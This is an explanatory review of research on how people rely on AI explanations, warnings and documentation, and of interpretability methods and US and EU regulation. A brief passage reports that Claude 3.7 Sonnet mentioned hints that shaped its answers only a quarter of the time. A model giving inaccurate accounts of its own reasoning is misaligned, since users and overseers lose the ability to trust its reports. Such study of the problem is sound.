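Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people to imagine publishing verdicts on whether claims were true. A language model gave a verdict and a percentage certainty for each of eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

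The model was right on half of the claims. For a third of the participants, the explanation only restated the verdict and its certainty. Another third saw an explanation of how the evidence supported the verdict, and the rest saw which parts of the evidence made the model more or less certain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same experiment in one of its chapters, so the two works provide one set of results.

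| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

On average, people used right verdicts 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference to this gap. Explanations did make people much less likely to open all the evidence. People appear to have used the explanations as a partial substitute for reading the evidence, with no measurable harm to their decisions.

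That substitution may have been safe because these explanations quoted the documents and showed how the quotations related to the verdict. The researchers had also lightly edited the explanations for quality. Some participants said they spotted mistakes in the model's logic by comparing the explanation with the evidence. This comparison would be harder with long documents, and a model could still quote selectively, which Warren and colleagues warn could be very persuasive.

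Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the model's verdicts. Their results make this likely but do not establish it, because every participant had access to the evidence. People could also consider the model's certainty, and they used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts but only 46.5% of low-certainty ones. The gap of 38 points between right and wrong verdicts is larger than any in Palod and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to establish that access to evidence was the cause, and choosing to do more research is a milder step than declaring an answer wrong.

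Participants read the embedded documents more than people usually read linked sources. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues give several possible reasons: the documents were one click away, the explanations referred to them, and checking facts may have seemed more important than answering general-knowledge questions.

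Participants who trusted the model less said that they used the evidence more often (a correlation of −0.29), and those who trusted it more were more likely to use its verdicts (0.43). These correlations don't establish that distrust made people check, because participants rated their trust at the end, after they had read the evidence. Some may have checked because they were already suspicious, as one participant described: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Others may have lost trust after reading the evidence. One participant said that the model seemed less trustworthy when its verdict contradicted the evidence.

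The correlation is also modest, since trust accounted for about 8% of the variation in how often people used the evidence. It is still another reason not to treat high trust scores as a success.

Participants wanted to know who had written the documents, but the researchers had deliberately hidden this. Some guessed the author from the style, or gave more credit to documents with statistics. If a model cites a national guideline for a recommendation, a physician does not have to guess the source, but she still has to check that the recommendation matches the guideline.

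### Explanations that cite the details of a question

People can also check an explanation against the question itself. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer without help, saw two AI systems' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then decided what to submit. The researchers recorded 1,440 such decisions.

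The teams were right 42.8% of the time on their own and 81.7% of the time after seeing the AI systems' answers. If they had always picked the better of the two AI answers, they would have been right 77.6% of the time. They therefore achieved complementary performance, which was rare in the earlier experiments. In 5.5% of cases, they reached the right answer although neither they nor the AI systems had started with it.

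Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, meaning that teams more often gave up a wrong answer for a right one. In one episode, an AI system agreed with a team's first answer with 95% confidence, while another suggested a different answer with 80% confidence. A player said he trusted the second system's citation more because it came from the text of the question. The team switched, and the new answer was right.

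The 12% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The paper does not specify whether it means 12 percentage points or a relative increase of 12%. The researchers also observed the explanations that 16 systems produced instead of assigning explanations at random. A system that cites clues well may also be more accurate, or may cite them well mainly on easier questions. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect.

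They also measured 57 features of each explanation and checked which ones predicted whether the AI's answer was right and which predicted whether the team chose it. Whether the answer was right could be predicted with 76% accuracy from how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question, and with 72% accuracy from how coherent its reasoning was. Teams' choices were more closely related to surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) or repeated words from the question (63%). Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both outcomes. This fits the argument that explanations help when people can verify the answer, but with 57 features, about three would pass the usual significance threshold for each outcome by chance.

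Teams seldom said they relied on explanations, according to an observer who coded their reasons from video recordings of their discussions. When teams revised an answer without agreement between the AI systems to guide them, they relied on their own knowledge in 75.2% of cases and were right in 90.9% of those. They relied mainly on an explanation in 9.8% of cases, or about 30 decisions, and were right in 83.3% of those. Explanations were a better guide than confidence scores, which led teams to the right answer only 54.5% of the time, but both figures come from a small number of decisions.

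An AI system's agreement could also mislead the teams. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. But the teams improved with practice. When the two systems disagreed, teams chose the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. Seeing how each system had done in earlier rounds helped them.

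Quiz players are unusually good at checking a cited clue against what they know. The physician could similarly check a rationale that refers to a visible feature of the spot. The lay people in the dermatology study could often see the feature too, but did not know whether it mattered.

### What developers ask of their models

People use a model's reasons to decide both whether to accept an answer and which system to consult. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people advice on everyday dilemmas from three AI advisers. One adviser argued from the values that mattered most to the participant but recommended the option those values were supposed to disfavour. Participants chose this adviser 40% of the time, more often than either the one that matched only their expected decision or the one that matched both their values and their expected decision.

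This preference weakened when participants considered the advisers for new tasks. Only 12% wanted none of the three when the adviser would just be consulted, but 38% did when it would act on their behalf. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone relied on the advisers appropriately. But someone who chooses an adviser for its reasons presumably expects those reasons to guide its later advice, and will be disappointed if the model wrote them only to suit the dilemma at hand.

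Some developers have published standards for how their models should explain themselves. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should not lie about itself or its reasoning, and should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude's reasoning before an answer can be exploratory, but it should reflect what really drives Claude's behaviour. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says its models should be open about what they did and did not do, how confident they are and what mistakes they made. It also allows OpenAI to withhold raw reasoning traces and show users a summary at most.

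These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but only tests can show whether the models do. Hint tests come close to measuring what Anthropic asks of reasoning traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints a quarter of the time, which is well short of that standard. But it predates the constitution, so we can't infer much from its result about how well later models comply.

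Honesty may also not be enough, because a model can describe its reasoning accurately only as far as it has access to what produced the answer. Users can benefit more easily from norms about stating limits. If the response mentions that the edge of the spot is out of focus, the physician can confirm this in the photograph and take another one.

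## Does it help to tell people in advance how a system works and where it fails?

In experiments, advance information about an AI system has helped people most when it concerned cases like the one they were judging. Telling them the system's overall accuracy helped little. Developers' documents often contain both kinds of information, but there is very little evidence that the documents themselves change anyone's decisions.

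The clinic could warn the physician that its skin system is unreliable on spots under fingernails. In the earlier example, knowing this gave her eight more right answers in 100 than always following the system. She can benefit without an explanation of any single diagnosis, but only if the system's errors follow a pattern that somebody has found and she can recognise.

### Why simple patterns of error are easier to learn

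In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call this pattern the system's error boundary. Formally, it is a function that takes a case and the system's answer and returns "true" if the answer is right and "false" otherwise. It differs from the decision boundary, which separates the spots the system labels malignant from those it labels harmless. Users form their own idea of the error boundary, and where that idea is mistaken, they follow wrong advice or reject right advice.

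Bansal and colleagues expected people to learn an error boundary more easily if it was simple and consistent. A boundary is simple if it takes few conditions to describe. For example, "the system errs on older patients with high blood pressure" is simpler than the same rule with "and on younger patients with low blood pressure" added. A boundary is consistent if the system always errs on the cases it describes and never on others.

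The researchers tested this in a game about an assembly line. An AI called Marvin said whether each object was defective, and online workers either accepted its answer or pressed a button to have the right answer computed. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves. They could do well only by learning when Marvin erred, from feedback after each object on whether they had chosen well.

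Workers earned more when all of Marvin's errors fit one combination of two features, such as red and square, than when they fit two such combinations. Workers earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. Even a simple pattern took time to learn. In one worker's game, Marvin always erred on small circles. The worker first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of their wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds.

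The consistency of the errors also mattered. When Marvin erred only on objects that fit the pattern, though not on all of them, the share of workers who chose the better action rose over time. When it erred on 85% of the objects in the pattern and 15% of the others, that share stayed close to half. The payments may partly explain this. Outside the pattern, accepting an answer that was right 85% of the time earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers who knew the pattern gained little and still occasionally lost 16 cents.

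The results probably overstate how well people learn, because Bansal and colleagues excluded the quarter of workers who performed worst. The workers also discovered the pattern for themselves, so the game shows that knowing an error boundary is useful but doesn't show whether telling people about it works. It does suggest a reason to tell the physician, who has far less chance than the workers to discover the pattern herself because she rarely sees a spot under a nail and may wait weeks for the pathologist's report.

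A warning can also go out of date when the system is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) considers how to update a system so that it still behaves as its users have learned to expect. A new version may be more accurate overall but make new mistakes on cases where users had learned to trust it. *Beyond Accuracy* cites evidence that such an update can make people's results worse. If the clinic's supplier replaces the skin model, the advice about nails may no longer hold.

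### Telling people about weak spots

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested the effect of telling people where an AI system often fails. They recruited 225 people online for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, others saw an AI's answer, and the rest saw both the answer and a short statement whenever a case belonged to a type that the AI often got wrong. For one type, the statement was that the model was only 20% accurate.

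The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its errors. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five cases in one group where it was weak, and one of the five in another.

On the hotel reviews and the birds, people who saw the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by between 6 and 22 percentage points on the reviews and between 0 and 16 on the birds. On the satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help, and neither kind of help made a significant overall difference. People who saw the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answers on any of the tasks. Each group had at most 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

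Describing the AI's errors helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that it tended to confuse. People could tell them apart without help. They did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answer, but did well again when they also read a description of this error.

In the hotel-review task, describing the AI's weak spots (reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks) did not improve accuracy on those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions gave people too little to act on. But a review could only be genuine or fake, so participants could have reversed the AI's answer whenever a description appeared. If they had done that and followed the AI on the rest, they would have been right on 26 of 30 reviews (19 + 3 + 4), or 87%. Their actual accuracy stayed below the AI's own 73%. Telling people where a system is usually wrong may therefore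 not be enough if they have no independent idea of the right answer.

On the reviews, people with descriptions outperformed people working alone because they did better on the ordinary cases, where the AI was nearly always right. When weak cases are labelled, people can also infer that the unlabelled ones are safer, and Cabrera and colleagues think this encouraged participants to follow the AI on those. The physician could gain in the same way if a warning about nails made her more willing to accept the system's advice on ordinary moles.

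Participants with descriptions did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more helpful than participants without them.

The AI's weak spots in this experiment were unusually extreme and easy to describe. A real system may be 75% accurate on one type of case and 90% on another, so a person who overrides it on every case of the weaker type will often reject correct advice. Participants had also heard that the AI was 90% accurate, which was too high for the cases they saw. Both groups with AI heard the same figure, so it does not explain differences between them, but it may have made both groups follow the AI more.

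### A general warning about a skin system

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied a vaguer kind of warning. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for how likely the lesion was to be a melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a heat map. Beforehand, each participant received one of five introductions:

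- a basic introduction with no example predictions
- an introduction with two examples of confident predictions
- an introduction with two examples of unconfident predictions
- an introduction with one example of each
- an introduction with one example of each and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction

Participants rated each prediction from 0 to 100 on how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus. Participants didn't have to decide what to do about a lesion, so the experiment measured attitudes rather than reliance.

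People who received the warning reported more trust than people who saw no examples, with averages of 73 and 67, and their estimates of accuracy were also about six points higher. Perhaps admitting a weakness made the developers seem competent or honest. A longer trust questionnaire after the task showed a similar difference, but it was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' general tendency to trust such systems and other differences between them.

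It is doubtful that the warning caused even the difference in the ratings of individual predictions. People who received it had also seen two examples, while the group with no examples had seen none. A fairer comparison is with people who saw one example of each kind but no warning. Their trust was only about two points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), and their estimates of accuracy did not differ significantly either.

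The higher ratings aren't clearly better calibrated either. A rise in trust from 67 to 73 improves calibration if the system's performance warrants a score of 80, but worsens it if the right score is 60. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by how far participants' ratings were from the system's actual performance, which they calculated in six ways. The warning group differed significantly from the group with no examples on three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy.

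Ventura and colleagues also divided the cases into five sets and showed each participant one set. The set accounted for 6.4% of the variation in trust, and the introduction accounted for another 5.4%. For calibration, the set accounted for 30.6% on average and the introduction for 3.2%. The researchers infer that people noticed how good the predictions were, and that experience with a system influences people more than what they hear about it beforehand.

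Some of that wider gap comes from how calibration is measured. If everyone reported a trust of 70 whatever they saw, people whose set contained 70% correct predictions would appear perfectly calibrated, and people whose set contained 90% would be 20 points off. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed any difference between the predictions.

Participants' calibration did not visibly improve with practice, but they never found out the correct diagnoses, whereas Marvin's users found out after every object whether they had chosen well. The participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so all three may have measured a single general impression.

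The warning was also hard to apply because someone who knows that blur can change a prediction still cannot tell whether it has changed a particular one. The physician could find out by taking a second photograph and comparing the results, but participants could not. A warning about fingernails is easier to use because the physician can see immediately whether it applies.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

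Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, gave people a number for each case and measured how they used it. They asked 272 people in the United States to judge whether individual Californians earned more or less than $80,000, using details such as age, education and working hours. After ten practice cases, participants could earn up to $4 extra for right answers on 40 more. They learned after each case whether they had been right. The AI was right on 80% of the cases.

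One group of participants worked alone, and a second saw only the AI's prediction. A third also learned that the AI was 80% accurate overall, and a fourth saw its confidence in each prediction. A fifth saw the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people.

To calculate that last figure, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the AI would err. The tree sorted people into groups based on their details, and the researchers then worked out how often the AI was right within each group. In the example from the instructions, the AI predicted an income below $80,000 for a 58-year-old council or county employee who had finished high school and worked 53 hours a week. Beneath the prediction, participants saw that the AI was right 80% of the time overall and 82.5% of the time for similar individuals.

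The table shows how accurate people were, and how their odds of following the AI compared with those of people who saw only its prediction. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high. The last two columns split the AI's errors into those where its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were below 80%, which would warn people of a possible mistake, and those where they were above 80%, which would mislead people.

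| What people saw | Accuracy | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice, low figures | Odds of following wrong advice, high figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy as well | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence as well | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people as well | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

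Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it more often but did not significantly improve their decisions. This is to be expected, since the figure is the same for every case and cannot help people decide when to follow the AI. People who saw the AI's confidence scores or its accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than people working alone, and slightly better than the AI.

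These numbers helped only when they correctly indicated whether the AI was right. People were less likely to follow a wrong prediction when its number was low, but when the number was high, they were more likely to follow it than if they had seen no number. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with high numbers. In a real system, the benefit would depend on how often errors came with low numbers, and it may be hard to make that happen often. The decision tree was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the AI would be right, which the researchers said was the best they could manage.

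The improvement was also small. People who saw the system's accuracy on similar cases were right 2.5 percentage points more often than people who saw only the prediction, which is one more right answer in 40. Behzad and colleagues did not test this difference in accuracy for statistical significance, and a rough calculation suggests that it could be due to chance.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) appears to present the same experiment to a medical audience. The experiment had 272 participants in five groups, and four of the article's five authors also wrote *Beyond Predictions*. Gurney and colleagues argue that doctors should see how a system performed on earlier cases like the current one. They correctly report that showing people the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, while showing its accuracy on similar cases did. But in the original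 figures, people did slightly better with confidence scores, so those figures give no reason to prefer showing accuracy on similar cases.

Gurney and colleagues also write that showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. But in the original results, people who saw this information were more likely to accept such errors than people who saw only the prediction. They accepted these errors somewhat less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not statistically significant.

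Participants who made better decisions did not report a better understanding of the AI. Gurney and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn how far to trust a system through exposure rather than explanation. However, every group had the same number of cases and the same feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of exposure and explanation. It shows only that people can use a number without feeling that they understand the system behind it. None of the evidence came from doctors treating patients, so we don't know whether they would respond the same way.

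### What model cards and similar documents contain

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short report to accompany a trained model. It describes who made the model, which uses they did and did not intend, and what data they used to train and test it, and it lists ethical concerns and other caveats. It also reports performance, ideally broken down by group and by conditions such as lighting. This breakdown could reveal part of an error boundary that a single score for the whole test set would hide.

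Researchers at Duke University adapted the idea for clinicians in 2020 with the "Model Facts" label, a one-page summary with sections on how to use a model and when not to. Their example label was for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients. The developers had neither trained nor tested the model on patients in intensive care, so the label included a warning not to use it there without further evaluation.

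A doctor can apply this warning easily because she knows which ward her patient is on. As Cabrera and colleagues recommend, it is simple, concerns a recognisable group of patients and tells her what to do. It means that nobody has checked the model in intensive care, not that the model is known to fail there. The label also gave general performance statistics, which are useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model but of little use for judging an individual patient.

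AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their new models. These long documents cover the whole product, including its safeguards. They report tests of dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse, honesty and other behaviour, and sometimes evidence from inside the model that the company considered before release. Their main readers are researchers, policymakers and business customers. A physician who wants to know whether a chatbot can assess a spot under a fingernail is unlikely to find the answer in a system card, since the company cannot test every use.

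The experiments above did not test any of these documents. Cabrera and colleagues and Behzad and colleagues tested single facts of the kind a document might contain, shown on the screen at the moment of decision. People usually have to click a link to reach a model card. In the earlier research on language models, people seldom clicked on links to sources, and they would probably open general documentation even less often.

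Documents may still affect reliance by influencing which system a hospital buys and which patients it uses the system for. A manager who reads that developers never tested a model in intensive care can keep it off that ward, so doctors there don't need to remember the warning. Experiments in which individuals judge one case after another cannot measure this benefit.

### European rules on instructions, oversight and explanations

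The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires documentation for systems it classes as "high-risk". These include AI used in areas such as hiring and credit, and AI in many regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. The skin system would probably qualify as such a device.

Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions that help the organisation using a system to interpret its output. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people. This content is broadly right, because physicians most need to know what reduces the system's accuracy. But clinic staff could leave even excellent instructions unread. The experiments suggest that the clinic should also show physicians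 the relevant warning when a case calls for it.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias. The physician can already override the system, but she often cannot tell when she should. A general reminder about automation bias might make her follow the system less often, but overall figures and general warnings have had discouraging results, so there is little reason to expect that she would get better at choosing when to follow it.

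If an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation comes after the decision and is meant to help the person affected, such as a rejected loan applicant, understand or challenge the result. It does not help the loan officer judge the system's advice. The right applies only to uses on the Act's list, and most diagnostic devices are high-risk for a different reason, so the physician's patient would probably not have it.

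The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. There is therefore no record yet of how instructions written under Article 13 affect people's reliance on these systems.

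### The American test of independent review

Under a 2016 US law, software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026 and recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it reaches its recommendations, and how well it performed in testing.

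The condition resembles Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer. A drug-interaction warning that cites the patient's prescriptions and a published guideline could meet this condition, because a doctor can check both. A description of how the algorithm works is less useful, since a doctor may understand it and still be unable to tell whether a particular recommendation is right. People who have the chance to review a recommendation may still not do so, and clinicians in the African primary care study often appeared to adopt harmful advice.

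The FDA would treat the skin system as a device however good its explanations were, because another of the four conditions for exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.

### The United States ends its model card rule

For a short time, the United States also required something close to a model card inside doctors' software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems, and providers need certified systems to take part in a Medicare incentive programme. ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied with certified software. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), this information was meant to help users decide for themselves whether a tool was fair, appropriate,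 valid, effective and safe.

According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the source attributes included a tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers had until the end of 2024 to provide them in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. The statement about uses outside a tool's scope comes closest to showing where the tool fails, but a developer could comply by providing a link that doctors never open.

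In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove these requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC justified the change by saying that nobody had shown the information was clinically useful and that removing the requirements matched the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

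ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC abandoned many of its other proposals but did remove all the source-attribute requirements. ONC also ended the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools.

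ONC's first reason is partly consistent with the experiments, which provide no evidence that a general document improves clinicians' decisions. But that is weak grounds for concluding that the information is useless, especially since the requirement had been in force for less than two years. The experiments also did not measure how far hospitals used the information to choose between products or to limit where they used a tool. They do suggest an alternative to repeal, which is to require that accuracy figures for similar patients appear beside the recommendation.

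The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers of predictive tools to check what duties they still have under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, where applicable, FDA requirements. A hospital can therefore still make information about how a tool works and where it fails a condition of purchase. It could ask for the tool's accuracy on the kinds of patients the hospital treats, and for a new error analysis whenever the developer updates the model.

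## How are explanations of a model's internal mechanism made, and how accurate are they?

To explain what happens inside a model, researchers look for patterns in the numbers it computes, describe these patterns in words or pictures, and test whether the patterns affect the output. Some of these explanations predict part of a model's behaviour, but so far none gives a complete account of how a large model reached a particular answer.

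A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer turns every piece of the input, such as a word or a small patch of a photograph, into a long list of numbers called an activation. One medical image model described below computes 768 numbers for each patch. A concept tends to correspond to a combination of these numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers. If we treat the list as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, the combination is a direction in that space. If the skin system represents "ragged edge" this way, the activations for ragged spots lie further along one direction than those for smooth spots.

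### Scoring a chatbot's personality

A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a personality trait. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used persona vectors to show people who were designing a chatbot how it would probably behave. The designer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions for the chatbot, and the interface scores the prompt on eight traits. The researchers built the vector for empathy as follows:

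1. A language model wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts, one asking for compassion and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 questions about situations such as a friend losing a job.
2. The chatbot's model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 responses.
3. Another language model rated the empathy of each response from 0 to 100. The researchers kept responses to compassionate prompts that scored above 50 and responses to detached prompts that scored below 50.
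4. They averaged the activations over all the words in each response, and then over all the responses of each kind.
5. They subtracted the detached average from the compassionate one. The result is the persona vector, b.

To score a new system prompt, they take the model's activation at the end of the prompt, a, and calculate how far it lies along b:

s = a·b / ||b||

Here a·b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and ||b|| is the length of b.

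Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 6) for compassionate responses and (2, 2) for detached ones. Then b, the difference between the averages, is (3, 4), and its length is 5. A new prompt with the activation (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. A prompt with the activation (−1, −3) scores −3, which predicts a detached response. A prompt with the activation (−2, 4) also scores 2, although it is far from (2, 1), because the score depends only on an activation's position along b.

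The interface divides each score by the most extreme score the researchers could produce for that trait, and shows the results as wedges around a ring. If the highest empathy score was 4, our first prompt would appear as 50% empathetic. Similarly, "50% hallucinatory" means only that a prompt lies half as far along the direction as the most extreme prompt the researchers tried, but a designer might think it means that half of the chatbot's answers will be false.

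### How well the scores fit

To validate the vectors, Karny and colleagues had a language model write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each of five levels of intensity. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the intended level accounts for. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, and about 0.56 for encouragement and sycophancy. It was 0.34 for hallucination, the trait that matters most to anyone who relies on a chatbot for facts. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is hard to elicit consistently, and that the model's safety training may have interfered.

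Even the high figures don't show that the scores predict behaviour, because the researchers compared the scores with the level of the trait that a language model was told to write into the prompt, not with what the chatbot then said. The difference between the two is especially large for hallucination, because a chatbot can follow an instruction to be truthful and still get a drug dose wrong. The researchers also used the same regressions to choose which layer to take activations from, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it would on new prompts. They later used these scores as the correct answers in testing whether people could predict their own chatbots' behaviour. A more direct test would be to score new prompts, let the chatbots hold conversations, and count the false statements.

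### Splitting activations into concepts

Researchers have to choose a trait before they can build a persona vector, but with a sparse autoencoder they can look for concepts without choosing them first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another model's activations. It converts each activation into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to rebuild the original activation from the few nonzero numbers. Each position in the list is a feature with its own direction, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the number at its position. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept.

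The features have no names at first. To name one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly. With scans, they can highlight the region where the feature is active and compare it with a known structure. With text, they can ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. The user sees a highlighted region or a short label.

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, used this method to flag likely mistakes by a model that outlines tumours in scans. They trained an autoencoder with 1,536 features on each of six layers, and trained a classifier to predict from the features whether an outline was wrong. When an outline failed, fewer features were active, and their activations were weaker. In one pair of prostate scans, features for parts of the prostate were active in both, but a "tumour" feature was strongly active only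 in the scan the model outlined correctly.

The researchers then tested the classifier on 158 prostate scans from a dataset they had not used for training. Given one failed and one successful outline, it rated the failure as riskier about 74% of the time. Measures based on the model's confidence did so between 48% and 53% of the time, no better than chance. But when the researchers set the classifier to get 95% of one group right (the failures or the successes), it misjudged 64% of the other. A hospital could use it to decide which outlines a radiologist should check first, but the radiologist would still need to check them all.

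The comparison also favours the autoencoders because the classifier was trained on labelled failures and the confidence measures were not. Part of the classifier's advantage may therefore come from this training rather than from the model's internal features.

The explanations are less well supported than the warnings. Two radiologists agreed with every feature label they were shown, but they saw only a selection of labels that had already passed an automatic check against annotated scans. Ma and colleagues report that people could not interpret some of the features that best predicted failure, so a physician might receive a correct warning without a usable reason. The system can also delete suspicious parts of an outline, which removes false tumours but cannot restore a tumour that the model missed.

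### Tracing the steps to an answer

A list of active features does not show how they led to the output. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described attribution graphs in 2025 to try to show this for a single prompt. The researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute that is made of features and trained to produce nearly the same results. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, remove the weakest connections, and group and label the features that remain. The user sees a diagram with arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the answer.

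In one example, a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from these and "capital" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the Texas features to reach its original answer.

### Predicting new cases

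Anyone can find a pattern in a few examples and name it, but an accurate name should let people predict when the feature will be active on inputs they have not seen.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested this on a search system for medical literature. Their main autoencoder had 3,072 features, of which at most 64 were active for any text. A small medical language model labelled each feature using the passages and questions that activated it most and two passages that did not activate it. For example, it labelled one feature "bone" and described it as reacting to texts about bone tissue and regeneration.

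Five medical experts read these descriptions and judged whether each feature would be active on a new passage. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages, and in all three errors they judged an active feature to be inactive.

This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the 30 features from the 60 easiest to interpret. With only 30 passages, the true success rate for even these clear features could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. In an automated test on a wider range of features, a language model's predictions correlated only 0.44 with the truth. On five text collections that were not used to train the autoencoder, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.33. Some of this weakness may come from the language model that made the predictions rather than from the labels.

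### Changing a feature and observing the output

A correctly labelled feature may still have no influence on the answer. For example, doctors often lay rulers beside worrying spots, so a feature for rulers will often be active when the skin system answers "malignant", even if the answer depends entirely on the spot's edge. Researchers can test whether a feature influences the answer by setting it to zero and checking whether the answer changes.

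*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a language model completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked as most important barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely.

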